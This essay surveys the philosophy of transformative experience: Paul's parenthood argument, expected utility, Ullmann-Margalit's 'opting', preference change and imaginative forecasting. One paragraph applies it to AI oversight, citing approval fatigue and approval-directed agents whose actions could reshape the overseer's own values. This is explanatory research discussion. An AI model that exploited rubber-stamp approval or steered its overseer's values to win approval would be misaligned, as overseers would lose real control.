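# Transformative experience and forecasting one's own future values

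## Transformative choices and the forecasts they call for

In a transformative choice, at least one option leads to an experience that teaches the chooser what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and substantially changes her core preferences or point of view. Becoming a parent is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also lists religious conversion, falling in love, and gaining or losing a sense such as hearing. The topic lies between the philosophy of mind and decision theory, which studies how to choose well under uncertainty. The American philosopher L. A. Paul brought it to its present prominence. She argues that people cannot rationally make such choices the way they usually try to, by imagining how each life would go and picking the one they prefer.

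In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to an audience of scientists, Paul (2014) considers someone who has no children, likes her life as it is and does not want any. Paul supposes that all the research indicates, and all her friends say, that once she is a parent she will rate parenthood far above the childless life. The real evidence is much more mixed, but even with a forecast this good, it is not clear what she should do with it. She will like being a parent because becoming one will have changed her. She does not share that liking now, so to act on the forecast she would have to let preferences she does not hold overrule the ones she does. If she stays childless, she may well be content with that too, in which case she would approve of either choice after making it.

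### What expected utility asks of a chooser

The standard account of rational choice shows where the trouble lies. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. A post on Oxford University Press's blog uses the homely example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on the walk to a friend's house. Put the chance of rain at 30 per cent and invent some utilities on a scale from 0 to 10:

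- Take the umbrella: (0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 6) = 5.4
- Leave it at home: (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7.0
- 7.0 is more than 5.4, so leave it at home.

Rain with an umbrella has a value of 4, carrying one under a clear sky 6, getting soaked 0, and a dry walk with both hands free 10. Above a 50 per cent chance of rain, the better choice changes from leaving the umbrella at home to taking it.

A chooser therefore has to supply the options, their possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome given each option, and a utility for each outcome. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, sets this out formally. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of an act A is

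$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} p(A > S)\, u(A \wedge S)$$

where S ranges over the possible states of the world, p(A > S) is the chooser's probability that S would be the state of the world if she performed A, and u(A ∧ S) is the utility, for her, of performing A in that state.

These numbers can be approximate. Paul (2015) allows this in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, since ordinary people can rarely do better. But the chooser must still be able to assign rough utilities to the outcomes. Even rules for deciding without probabilities, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, require them.

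The umbrella calculation also takes for granted that the person who gets wet dislikes rain about as much as the person who left the umbrella behind. This assumption fails in Pettigrew's main example, in which someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. She now values time with friends above time with family, and she knows that adopting would reverse the order. If we set aside uncertainty about what will happen, she might now assign a utility of 3 to adopting and 7 to not adopting, but as a parent she would assign them 8 and 2. The formula allows only one utility for adopting, but her present utilities favor not adopting and those she would have as a parent favor adopting.

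### A guide to deliberation or a test of consistency

Decision theory can serve as a guide to deliberation or as a test of whether a person's preferences are consistent, and Paul's argument applies only to its use as a guide. The test belongs to what Pettigrew calls the preference-first conception, which starts from the preferences a person already has among her options. These must meet certain conditions to be consistent: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, she should prefer tea to water. Decision theorists have proved that when preferences meet a full set of such conditions, they can be represented as a ranking by expected utility, with a unique assignment of probabilities and an assignment of utilities that is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. On this view the numbers summarise the preferences and so cannot justify them. If a man explains his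 preference for having a child by saying that it has the higher expected utility, he is only restating the preference.

The deliberative conception treats probabilities and utilities as real attitudes that a person can consult before she has settled what she prefers and cite afterwards to defend her choice. Transformative choices challenge this conception. A prospective parent can have consistent preferences without knowing what parenthood is like, but to work out from her utilities what she ought to prefer, she needs a utility for parenthood that she may have no way to estimate.

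Paul grants that the more sophisticated practitioners of decision theory often use it to evaluate decisions and leave open how people should deliberate, so she does not offer her argument as a criticism of the theory. This concession does little to weaken her argument, because guides for prospective parents recommend exactly the kind of deliberation she attacks, including picturing oneself in five and ten years' time, and many couples take themselves to be deliberating this way when they discuss having a baby.

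### Learning what it is like, and coming to want other things

The word "transformative" covers two kinds of change that can occur separately. In an epistemically transformative experience, a person learns what the experience is like and could not have learned this any other way. Paul's clearest example is a traveller choosing breakfast in Thailand. She can have ripe pineapple, which she knows and likes, or ripe durian, which she has never tried. One chef calls durian's taste indescribable, and other people have compared it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Some eaters are disgusted, while others call it the king of fruits. The traveller cannot choose by asking which taste she prefers, because she knows only one of them. A single bite of durian would teach her the other, but it would change very little else about her, such as her friendships, politics or ambitions.

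A personally transformative experience substantially changes a person's core preferences or point of view. Emigration can do this. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. This change is easiest to isolate in an emigrant who spent several years in the new country as a student. She already knows what daily life there is like, whereas someone who has never tasted durian doesn't know what it tastes like. Twenty years after moving back there, she may still find that she cares about different things and would organise her life around them.

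Paul thinks a first child brings both changes together for most people, though she allows that some parents keep much the same core preferences. When the two changes coincide, each makes the other harder to deal with. Ignorance about durian is harmless, so the traveller can flip a coin. Someone who could foresee a change in her values in detail could at least argue with herself about it. But a prospective parent may face a change in what she cares about most without knowing which way it will go, because that depends on an experience she has not had.

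### Where the debate comes from

The idea that some knowledge requires experience comes from a dispute about consciousness. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned everything there is to know about the physical world, including how eyes and brains respond to light. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. David Lewis rejected that conclusion but agreed about the need for experience. He wrote in "What Experience Teaches" that nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite, a dark Australian spread, from lessons about it, however thorough. Paul takes no side on physicalism. She needs only the point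 on which Jackson and Lewis agree, and she adds the practical consequence that Mary cannot tell before she leaves her room whether red will delight or frighten her.

The idea that a choice may change the chooser has a separate history. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. In her account, the smallest decisions are those where people have no reason to prefer either option, such as two cans of the same soup, and simply pick one. The largest decisions transform the person who makes them. Her *Opting*, a summary in German from 1984–85, already distinguishes small, medium and big decisions and describes the big ones as self-transforming.

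Paul joined these two lines of thought. A draft of her parenthood paper was circulating by February 2013, when the blog post *Can Parenthood Be A Rational Choice?* (2013) called its argument unconvincing and probably invalid. The paper prepared the way for her book *Transformative Experience*, which opens with a person invited to become a vampire. The book was published in 2014, but the journal version of the paper did not come out until April 2015.

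### Three things a forecast might be about

Someone facing a transformative choice might want to predict how the experience will feel, what she will value afterward, or whether she will then approve of having chosen it. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another, though people easily switch between them in conversation ("you'll love it", "you'll see things differently", "you won't regret it").

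In ordinary life, how people feel about their situation can differ from how much they value it. The post on Oxford University Press's blog imagines a parent who wishes he had bonded more with his child and had more control over his time, but who would still rather have his child than be childless. If he had correctly predicted these disappointments and concluded that he would prefer to be childless, he would have been wrong, because becoming a parent increased how much he values being one by enough to outweigh them.

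A person can also predict his future values correctly without knowing whether he will approve of them. In a note to her paper, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to turn into the "boring type" that his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became boring in much the way he had foreseen, and was happy. His forecast of his later character was accurate, but it did not settle whether he would mind the change. Apparently he did not, and he seems to have approved of his new preferences. Another man might take a lucrative job, come to care about money more than most things, just as he predicted, and regret the change.

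Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the story depends on second-order preferences, which are preferences about what preferences to have. The man's earlier self did not want to have his later self's preferences, but his later self is glad to have them. She does not say whether he chose rightly, and asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Of the three forecasts, the one about approval bears most directly on the decision, since it concerns the choice itself and can take feelings and values into account. It is also the easiest to misread. Approving of a choice is more than enjoying the result. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely can be glad to be home and still condemn the drive. The choice may also change the standards by which the later self judges it, so a prediction that she will approve may come true only because the choice has made her someone who does.

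Designers of AI systems can face the same forecasting problem. Suppose that an AI agent should do only what an overseer, the person or group whose approval it is meant to seek, would approve of. The agent could ask before each action, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. Approval also becomes less informative if people give it without careful review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that reviewing can become habitual, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect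 fatigue. An alternative is approval prediction, in which the system estimates what the overseer would say instead of asking. Arbital's *Approval-directed agents* describes a version in which the system estimates the rating that the overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. For booking a flight, it hardly matters whether the imagined overseer answers before or after the flight, because her values will be the same. The timing matters much more when the action would change the overseer, as a new system of schooling might change a society that had to approve it. The overseer's earlier and later answers may then differ as a prospective parent's judgment may differ from a parent's. To predict the later answer, the system has to forecast the judgment of someone whose values its own action will have helped to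 form.

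## Deciding whether an outcome will change the values that judge it

Most uncertain choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, don't require a forecast of the chooser's future values. So a forecaster, whether the chooser or someone predicting on her behalf, first has to work out whether the outcome will leave those values roughly the same.

### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit proposed four marks of a big decision and called decisions with all four "opting." First, the decision is likely to alter the person's core, meaning both their beliefs and their utilities, more or less abruptly. Ullmann-Margalit grants that every choice changes people a little and that they change as they grow older, but she means a sharper change. Second, the decision is irrevocable, because going back is impossible or would take too great a sacrifice. It may not even make sense to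 talk of going back, since whoever returned would be a different person. Third, the person must believe that they have a genuine choice between at least two viable options and that the choice will change their core for good. Fourth, the option they reject stays with them as a shadow. An account of someone's life can usually leave out the options they rejected, but an account of Edward VIII, one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, can hardly leave out the throne. The person may even judge whether their life has gone well by comparing it with the option they rejected.

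Only the change to the core bears directly on whether the person who later judges the outcome will have different values. Irrevocability makes a bad forecast harder to recover from. The shadow is a reason to forecast the consequences of refusing as well as accepting, since Ullmann-Margalit points out that someone who turns down a new life may find that the old one is not quite the same. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025), which describes a psychological framework for studying such choices, is less strict about irrevocability. It calls them "often irreversible", and its examples include quitting a job and reporting a sexual assault. The looser standard seems better for forecasting, because a person can quit a job, return a year later and still have come to care about different things. Ullmann-Margalit also excludes turning points that people do not choose,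 such as an accident or a call-up to fight in a war. This makes sense in an essay about decisions, but being conscripted may change a person's values as much as volunteering would.

Either belief can be missing. In converting, the person knows that her life is about to change but does not feel that she has a choice. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that this was true of Tolstoy when he went to live among peasants, and of the Apostles. Converts also tend to look back on their old lives as wrong or wicked. In drifting, the person makes decisions without seeing that they add up to a big one. For example, she takes a one-year post, renews it, and realizes only much later that she has settled her career. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study which found that many lawbreakers drift into a life of crime without deciding on it at any single point.

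The three can look alike from outside. Emigration may be any of them, and a change of religion need not be a conversion in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Gustav Mahler, for example, became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career. A forecaster can't simply ask the person, either. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they sometimes disguise it from themselves as a series of small decisions or as something they have no choice about.

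Still, converting and drifting pose different problems for a forecast of approval. A convert will probably approve of having converted, because converting usually involves condemning the old life. For the same reason, her approval is weak evidence that she chose well. With drifting, the forecaster has to judge the whole series of steps, because checking one at a time may show that no step changes much and lead her to conclude that the series changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about love, where neither the first coffee nor the first dinner transforms anyone, though a relationship of several decades does.

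### New values or new information

A person may come to want something new without any change in what she fundamentally cares about. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She has no preference until she learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and then she strongly prefers it. They call this a derived preference change because it follows from new information and the desire she had all along for a winning ticket.

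Standard decision theory copes easily with such changes. When the ticket-holder learns that some proposition A is true, her new probability for any proposition X should be the one she previously gave X on the supposition that A was true:

$$Q(X) = P(X \mid A)$$

Before the draw, she gives the left-hand ticket a 0.001 per cent chance of winning. She reads its number as 12345, so on the supposition that 12345 wins, she gives the ticket a 99.999 per cent chance, with the remainder allowing for a misreading. If 12345 comes up, she adopts the higher figure. Before the draw, she could have listed which ticket she would want after each possible result, and she would have agreed with every choice.

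A preference is basic (Strohmaier and Messerli say "fundamental") if the person does not hold it because of another preference combined with her beliefs. Suppose an amateur cellist doesn't want children because he expects a child to end his playing. This preference is derived, so he may start to want a child if he discovers that everyone else in his quartet has children, even though music matters to him just as much as before. A second cellist correctly expects that having a child will mean giving up playing. He has one anyway, and finds that he minds the loss far less than he used to think he would. This is a basic change, because music now matters less to him when he weighs it against his child, and he may have no deeper preference that explains why.

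The example of the two cellists suggests testing this by giving the earlier self all the later self's information and asking her again. If she now agrees with the later self, the change is in a derived preference. If she still disagrees, some basic preference has probably changed. Nobody can run this test in full when part of the later self's information is what the experience is like.

Sometimes a person gains new information and new values at the same time. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who gets a letter telling her that someone she loved has died, and who then loses her taste for company. They count this change as basic, though it may look derived because information caused it. The death doesn't give her a reason to prefer evenings alone in the way that the draw gives the ticket-holder a reason to prefer the left-hand ticket. The letter changed what she likes, and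 the change didn't depend on anything else she wanted. In a real case, some of the change might well be derived. Perhaps she also avoids company because she expects other guests to ask about the death, and that part of the change may reverse once people stop asking.

The distinction also matters where only beliefs change. Strohmaier and Messerli note that one believer may want to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. They may behave identically for years, but if both lose their faith, only the first still has her reason to do good. A forecaster who knew only their past behavior, and not which preference was basic for each woman, could not predict this difference.

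The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic preferences, or tastes, are stable and even universal, and that apparent changes come from changes in information and costs. On this view, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and would not be seen in them now have always wanted social distinction, which shoulder pads no longer provide. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that such explanations often require inventing a hidden good for each case, which can be as arbitrary as assuming that tastes changed. They add that if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin never changed a basic one, and the same may be true of pregnancy and growing up.

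Their reply seems right, but even if Stigler and Becker's theory were correct, it would help a forecaster less than one might expect, because it would rule out personal transformation but not epistemic transformation. Suppose the second cellist always wanted closeness above everything, and music used to be his best source of it. His basic values would then have stayed the same, but he still would not have known beforehand how much closeness a child would bring him, and he may have had no way to find out except by having one.

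### Growth in awareness

Philosophers disagree about what kind of ignorance is involved in not knowing beforehand what an experience will be like. Daniel Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024) cites Yoaav Isaacs for the position that transformative decisions are simply decisions with a lot of uncertainty. It also reports a rival proposal by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, who in 2022 treated the epistemic challenge as a case of awareness growth, which means coming to recognise possibilities or distinctions that were missing from one's earlier picture of the options. The expected-utility formula sums over a list of possible states of the world. Under ordinary uncertainty, the chooser doesn't know which state on the list is the true one, whereas a chooser who expects her awareness to grow thinks the list itself is faulty.

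A list of possible outcomes can be faulty because it leaves one out. A woman thinking about parenthood might picture a child who grows up and leaves home, and a child who dies young, but never a child who will need her care for as long as she lives. When the third possibility occurs to her, her awareness grows by expansion. Her awareness grows by refinement when she learns to divide an outcome already on her list, such as being happy with a child. The Stanford entry quotes the novelist Zadie Smith, who finds that her child gives her not so much pleasure as joy, a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight". Someone who had not yet learned to distinguish joy from pleasure would have listed both as happiness.

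Refinement disrupts a forecast less than expansion does. If the woman thought she had a 70 per cent chance of being happy, she can divide that 70 per cent between joy and pleasure. It is harder to keep the utility she gave to happiness, because she may value the two very differently. With expansion, she has to take probability from the old possibilities and give it to the new one, and learning that she had overlooked something so important may also make her doubt the odds she gave to the rest.

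She can prepare for some of this by adding an entry for "something I haven't thought of" and giving it a rough probability, perhaps based on how often she has been surprised before. She can also keep some money and free time in reserve, which would help with many different surprises. But she can't give the extra entry a well-founded utility, since its value depends on what it turns out to contain. She also can't list a preference for each possible result, as the ticket-holder can, because she can't yet describe some of the results. Ullmann-Margalit had already described a version of this problem, arguing that a big decision can change how a person divides up the world, so that the old probabilities no longer determine the new ones. The ticket-holder's new probabilities, by contrast, follow from her old ones plus the news.

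Epistemic transformation cannot just be awareness growth, though. A friend could mention lifelong care to the woman, and her awareness would grow without any new experience. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom the Stanford entry also discusses, gives the example of a giraffe drinking coffee, which would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. Most people have never thought of this, but they understand it at once. Much of what surprises new parents may be similar, in which case they could have learned it by talking to the right people. If epistemic transformation is a kind of awareness growth, it must be the kind that only experience can bring about.

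Awareness growth can also make the conflict between earlier and later selves look less stark. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that if a person need not have a preference between every pair of options, then gaining a preference where she had none counts as preference change. The woman who comes to prefer joy to pleasure is not overruling her earlier self, who had no opinion on the matter, but the second cellist is, because his earlier self had definite views about giving up music.

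### Whether transformation is relative to the person

Parenthood may not be transformative for every parent. Elizabeth Harman, in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), rejects the claim that women cannot know in advance what pregnancy and parenthood are like. According to the Stanford entry, she argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what it is like. Meena Krishnamurthy argues similarly about babysitting and raising a cat.

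Paul answered her critics in *Transformative choice* (2015). According to the Stanford entry, she replied to Harman that someone with similar enough experience may know what parenthood is like, but has already been through the transformation, so the arrival of her first child is not transformative for her. On this view, whether an experience transforms someone depends on her history.

This reply risks making the claim true by definition. If an experience counts as epistemically transformative only when the person could not have known beforehand what it was like, no one can be a counterexample. Anyone who did know will count as having been transformed earlier, perhaps at fourteen, when she was looking after her brother. It is then trivially true that no one can know what a transformative experience is like before having it, but a prospective parent still needs to know whether, given her particular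 past, having a child would be transformative for her.

Paul can make the claim substantive again by saying in advance which earlier experiences are enough. One contributor to *Transformative experiences* (2015), a blog discussion with Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom, attempts this. Arguing along Paul's lines, the contributor says that having nieces or babysitting does not make parenthood any less transformative, because what transforms people is forming the attachment between parent and child. Researchers could test this by asking childless people who have brought up a sibling, and others who have only babysat, to predict what they will care about as parents, and then checking whether the first group predicts better. If the babysitters did just as well, attachment would not be the experience that matters. The same contributor adds that the change in preferences depends partly on the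 particular child. This makes Paul's reply to Harman harder to defend, since a woman who brought up her brother has not met her daughter. This dependence also suggests that a second child could transform a parent again.

Amy Kind argues instead that transformative experiences differ from others in degree, and that a person with a good enough imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. The point about degree is plausible even if imagination can't do this. Someone who has brought up a sibling surely knows more about what parenthood is like than someone who has never held a baby, even if neither knows everything. A forecaster then doesn't need to classify each outcome as either transformative or not. She can ask how much the person already knows about what the experience is like and how far the person's basic preferences are likely to change. The less the person knows and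 the larger the likely change, the less she should trust the forecast. Kind's view fits parenthood better than it fits gaining a new sense, because a person blind from birth may have had no experience close enough to sight to build on.

### Four claims about what nobody can know

People who say that a later judgment is impossible to forecast may mean any of four things:

1. The chooser cannot imagine the later judgment.
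2. The chooser cannot know it by any route, including other people's reports.
3. No observer can know it either.
4. There is as yet no fact about it to know.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. Paul's argument is mainly about the first. She does hold that other people's reports are not enough for the kind of choice she cares about, but her reason is that people who relied on them would not be choosing authentically, by values they themselves had assigned. That objection could hold even if the reports were accurate.

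Researchers could test the claim about imagination by asking people to imagine an outcome, write down how they expect to judge it, and report their actual judgment after living with it. The closest evidence so far is about feelings. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is evidence against the idea that imagination fails specifically for transformative experiences. But people may be poor at predicting their feelings in both cases, and the finding doesn't test whether they can predict what they will approve of.

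Ullmann-Margalit goes further than Paul. She wrote in *Opting* that the person's later basis for judging what is rational is "unknown and unknowable", and she made no exception for choosers who ask other people. Yet the man who feared becoming boring had made a fairly good forecast by looking at his friends with children. One anecdote, which she had only heard from others, can't show that such forecasts are usually good, but it does show that "unknowable" is too strong as a general rule. A better test would be whether choosers who consult parents, or records of how parents' values changed, predict better than those who rely on imagination alone. Even then, a chooser might learn only how likely her values are to change. That won't satisfy someone who demands certainty about her own case before calling it knowledge, but this is a stricter standard than she would apply to a weather forecast.

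Whether an observer could do better depends partly on what observers can see. Ullmann-Margalit remarks in a note to *Big Decisions* that marriage is rare in any one life but common in a population, so institutions can view it very differently from the people marrying. An observer can compare thousands of cases, and may also notice that a friend is drifting before the friend does. The fair test is to record observers' predictions before the change and check them against what the person says afterwards. But each person takes only one of the options, so the test cannot show what a woman who stayed childless would have said as a mother. People who choose parenthood may also differ from those who refuse it in ways that affect how they would judge parenthood. Groups are also easier to predict than individuals. The Stanford entry notes that public policies which nudge people towards a choice depend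 on responses being somewhat predictable, but that this is compatible with not knowing how any given individual will respond.

Checking a prediction of one's later judgment is pointless if there is no such judgment for it to match. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) asks whether people have any preferences to base a decision on. If people construct preferences when asked for them, the later judgment may not exist until someone asks. Researchers could test for this by asking parents the same question in several wordings. If a parent approves of her choice under one wording and regrets it under another, with nothing else changed, there may be no single judgment that a forecaster could have predicted correctly. Ruth Chang gives a different reason for doubt. She argues that when a person's other reasons do not settle a choice, she can settle it by committing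 herself, and that the commitment helps to make her who she is. On this view, part of what will shape the later judgment does not exist while she is still deciding.

A forecaster can still give good odds when there is not yet a fact to know. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists can predict very accurately how likely it is to decay within the hour. If parents' later judgments were open in the same way, a forecaster could not know which judgment a particular woman would reach, but he might still be right to give her a 70 per cent chance of approving. If instead her answer depended on how someone worded the question, he would also have to specify the wording.

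## Forecasting later values from one's own imagination

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, gives the name "imaginative forecasting" to the method that Paul criticises, in which a chooser pictures each outcome and notices which she prefers. Friedman sets out Paul's argument in nine steps, but the parts that bear on a forecast come down to four premises:

1. To choose authentically, a person has to imagine what each outcome would be like for her and give it a value on that basis.
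2. She cannot accurately imagine a new kind of experience before she has it.
3. She therefore cannot give a value to an outcome that includes such an experience.
4. If the experience will also change her core preferences, the values she would use to assess it now are not the values by which she will later judge the result.

If all four premises are true, nobody can make a transformative choice both rationally and authentically. Premise 2 concerns what an experience feels like to the person having it, and Premise 3 links that feeling to how much the experience is worth to them. Premise 4 concerns values, and it would be a problem even for someone who could foresee every feeling exactly. Premise 1 concerns the method of choosing. Without it the others would matter less, because a person who could not imagine an outcome might still evaluate it in some other way.

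Paul also assumes that a preference is rational only if the person bases it on information about the outcomes. Friedman illustrates this with two ice-cream flavors, Abracadabra and Zoolander. A customer may prefer one for its name, but she has no informed preference until she learns that one is mint chocolate chip and the other is Oreo. Decision theorists who test only for consistency would accept her first preference as rational. Hume went further and denied that any preference could be contrary to reason. Friedman finds Paul's stricter view plausible. If a blow to the head gave a man a perfectly consistent set of beliefs, most people would consider them less rational than beliefs he had formed from evidence, and something similar may be true of preferences.

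### Authentic choices

Paul accepts that people can form rational preferences without imaginative forecasting, for example by relying on moral considerations or on what parents tell them. She objects that these preferences would not be authentic, because the chooser would not have worked out the values for herself. In the discussion after her 2014 talk, Paul mentioned informed consent and advance directives, where everyone expects the patient to think carefully about what she wants. She finds it unsatisfying to tell the patient to replace this reflection with something else.

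People seem to approach such choices differently from other choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, who gave participants short stories in which deliberation favored one option and intuition another. In one story, participants chose between a partner who was the better match on paper, according to a method they were told to assume was accurate, and a partner who gave them a better gut feeling. They strongly favored the second. When participants thought that a choice involved authenticity, they favored intuition over deliberation. This suggests that people care about authenticity, as Paul says, but it is weaker evidence that authenticity requires imagination, because having a gut feeling about someone is different from imagining life with that person in twenty years.

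Friedman doubts that the requirement makes sense. A woman who badly wants a child may have wanted one for as long as she can remember, or only since meeting her nephew the other day, or because she read the research. Friedman can't see why acting on a deeply held desire would be inauthentic in any of these cases, since the desire is the woman's own however she came by it.

Another objection starts from Paul's own account of authenticity. If a preference is authentic only when the person has accurately imagined the outcome, and nobody can accurately imagine parenthood, then the woman's lifelong wish for a child was never authentic. If she gave up the wish because of discouraging research, she would not be replacing an authentic preference with an inauthentic one. Paul could loosen the definition so that a lifelong wish counts as authentic because the woman identifies with it. But Paul would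 then have to explain why the woman could not come to identify in the same way with a wish that began with the research.

Critics also deny that decision theory would require the woman to give up her wish to have a child. She can keep it if the theory is only a test of whether her preferences are consistent. If Paul treats the theory as a guide to deliberation, Paul needs a reason why a rational person must maximise expected utility, and the theorems that decision theorists usually cite do not supply one. Suppose the woman reads that most parents become less happy and lowers the utility she consciously gives parenthood from 8 to 3. She gives staying childless a 6, but she still prefers to have a child. If her preferences as a whole are consistent, the theorems guarantee only that she is maximising expected utility on some set of utilities, which need not be the ones she finds by introspection.

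Friedman concludes that the unwelcome result comes from Paul's additional requirements, not from decision theory, but grants that decision theory may leave out much of what matters in real choices. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) likewise presents Paul's conclusion as conditional on what she regards as the cultural paradigm for rational decisions.

A forecaster can set most of this dispute aside, because a prediction can be accurate whether or not she reached it authentically. She has a reason to rely on imagination only if it predicts well or if she has no better method.

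### Building an experience from familiar parts

People can sometimes imagine a new experience by combining old ones. In the discussion of Paul's talk, Molly Crockett described a study by Helen Barron and Tim Behrens of how people decide about unfamiliar foods made from familiar ones, such as a raspberry and avocado milkshake. The researchers could see traces of both ingredients in people's brain activity while they were deciding. Crockett suggested distinguishing experiences that are unknowable from those that people have never had but can simulate. Paul agreed that people can imagine some new experiences by combining familiar parts, but said that having a child had not seemed to her like one of them.

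Krishnamurthy compares parenthood to babysitting and raising a cat, which makes parenthood more like the milkshake. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, starts instead from facts that are not about feeling, such as the sleep and money new parents lose. He argues that what an experience is like supervenes on such facts together with what the person is like, so the experience could not feel different unless those facts or the person were different. Many people already know how it feels to be short of sleep and money, so they can form reasonable expectations about parenthood. Sharadin thinks these expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of choosing rational.

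Supervenience alone does not help the chooser much. The taste of durian presumably depends on the chemistry of the fruit and the eater's tongue and brain, but a chemist who had never tasted one could not work out the taste from a list of compounds. The chooser also needs past experience of how particular facts feel, alone and in combination. A graduate student may know what four hours' sleep does to her without knowing what it is like to get up for the third time to a baby she loves. Love might make the tiredness easier to bear, or add fear to it.

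Zimmerman and Ullman modelled how people estimate what a new experience will be like from the most similar experiences they have had. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably expect a yellow grape not to be wildly different. Someone who has never eaten a grape can judge from other fruit, though presumably with less confidence. On this account, people can make an informed decision about trying something new without knowing exactly what it will be like.

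But people do need to pick the right past experiences for comparison. Paul said in discussion that she could choose a chocolate chip cookie because she knew what kind of experience it was, and David Pizarro asked why the category was "chocolate chip cookie" and not "baked good in Connecticut". Useful comparisons can also come from outside the obvious category. Paul suggested that eating every other fruit would not teach someone what durian tastes like, while years of sewage work might give her some idea. Similarly, a prospective parent might rely on her memories of babysitting, even though she could learn more about broken nights and being needed from her memories of nursing a dying relative. If she can't tell which of her experiences is most like parenthood, she may be confident in a poor estimate.

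### Imagination as a skill

*What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) describes "imaginative scaffolding", which means adding to, subtracting from and modifying past experiences. A hiker who has walked other desert trails and seen pictures of oases can use it to work out what a hike to a particular oasis would be like. Paul says that scaffolding fails for new kinds of experience, and that biting into another strawberry is not a new kind even if it tastes slightly different from the last. Kind replies that it is hard to say what counts as a new kind. Her example is a seasoned climber who has been up Kilimanjaro and used ice axes and oxygen masks. Climbers say that Everest changes your life, but this climber already knows dangerous and exhausting mountains, so Everest is a new kind of experience for her only if climbing Everest counts as a kind of its own.

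Kind's main example is parental love. She thinks someone who loves her parents, friends and dog may be able to work out what romantic love is like before she feels it, and that the same should be true of parental love. Those who try and fail may simply be poor imaginers. Kind once watched a street performer fold himself into a small glass box. Most people couldn't do this, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody could. Some people are comparably skilled at imagining. The inventor Nikola Tesla designed and ran machines in his head before sketching them, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin tested her cattle-handling equipment in imagination, with different breeds and in different weather, before anyone built it.

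Most prospective parents may not try very hard to imagine what being a parent would be like. Kind admits that she did not, and she compares the few minutes that people might spend on it with her son's practice of a trick serve at table tennis. He tried the serve hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before it worked about one time in three.

These examples show that imagination can be accurate and that people should not give up on it after a few minutes. But Kind's son could see where each ball landed, and Grandin could eventually watch cattle walk through the finished equipment. A prospective parent gets no comparable feedback on her picture of parental love until she has a child. Tesla and Grandin were predicting how machines and animals would behave, and someone good at that may be bad at predicting her own feelings.

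Kind mentions some more direct evidence. When she presented the paper, a few audience members said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children, and all of them reported getting it more or less right. However, they were comparing parenthood with their memory of what they had imagined, and becoming parents may have changed that memory.

Arpaly blames people's poor imaginations too, but her account points to a different remedy. People not only overlook details but also overestimate how well they can imagine things, so they reject evidence that would help them. The Stanford entry gives the example of a depressed person's relatives who do not believe his reports of how he feels. More practice at imagining depression might help them, but they would do better to start by trusting their imaginations less and listening to him.

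Gaining a new sense remains the hardest case for all these critics. Kind doubts that anyone could imagine having an electric or magnetic sense, and she does not claim that Mary could imagine red from her black-and-white room. She does mention the philosopher Paul Churchland's suggestion that, if color experiences had parts that people have not yet learned to notice, Mary might be able to imagine red by combining experiences she already has. He compares this to the way a trained musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from the names of its notes, even though an untrained listener hears the chord as a single sound.

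Kind thinks that even if this failed for Mary, she would be an unimportant exception, because few everyday decisions are like hers. But the exception matters a great deal for some people. One of Paul's examples is a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. He knows no sounds that he could use to imagine others.

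### From a partial picture to a value

People may be able to imagine a new experience well enough to judge roughly what it is worth, even if nobody can imagine it exactly. Friedman calls the missing part "exact phenomenal information" and asks why people should need it. A prospective parent already knows something about how parenthood feels, and she can consider whether she can afford a child and whether she wants to give someone life.

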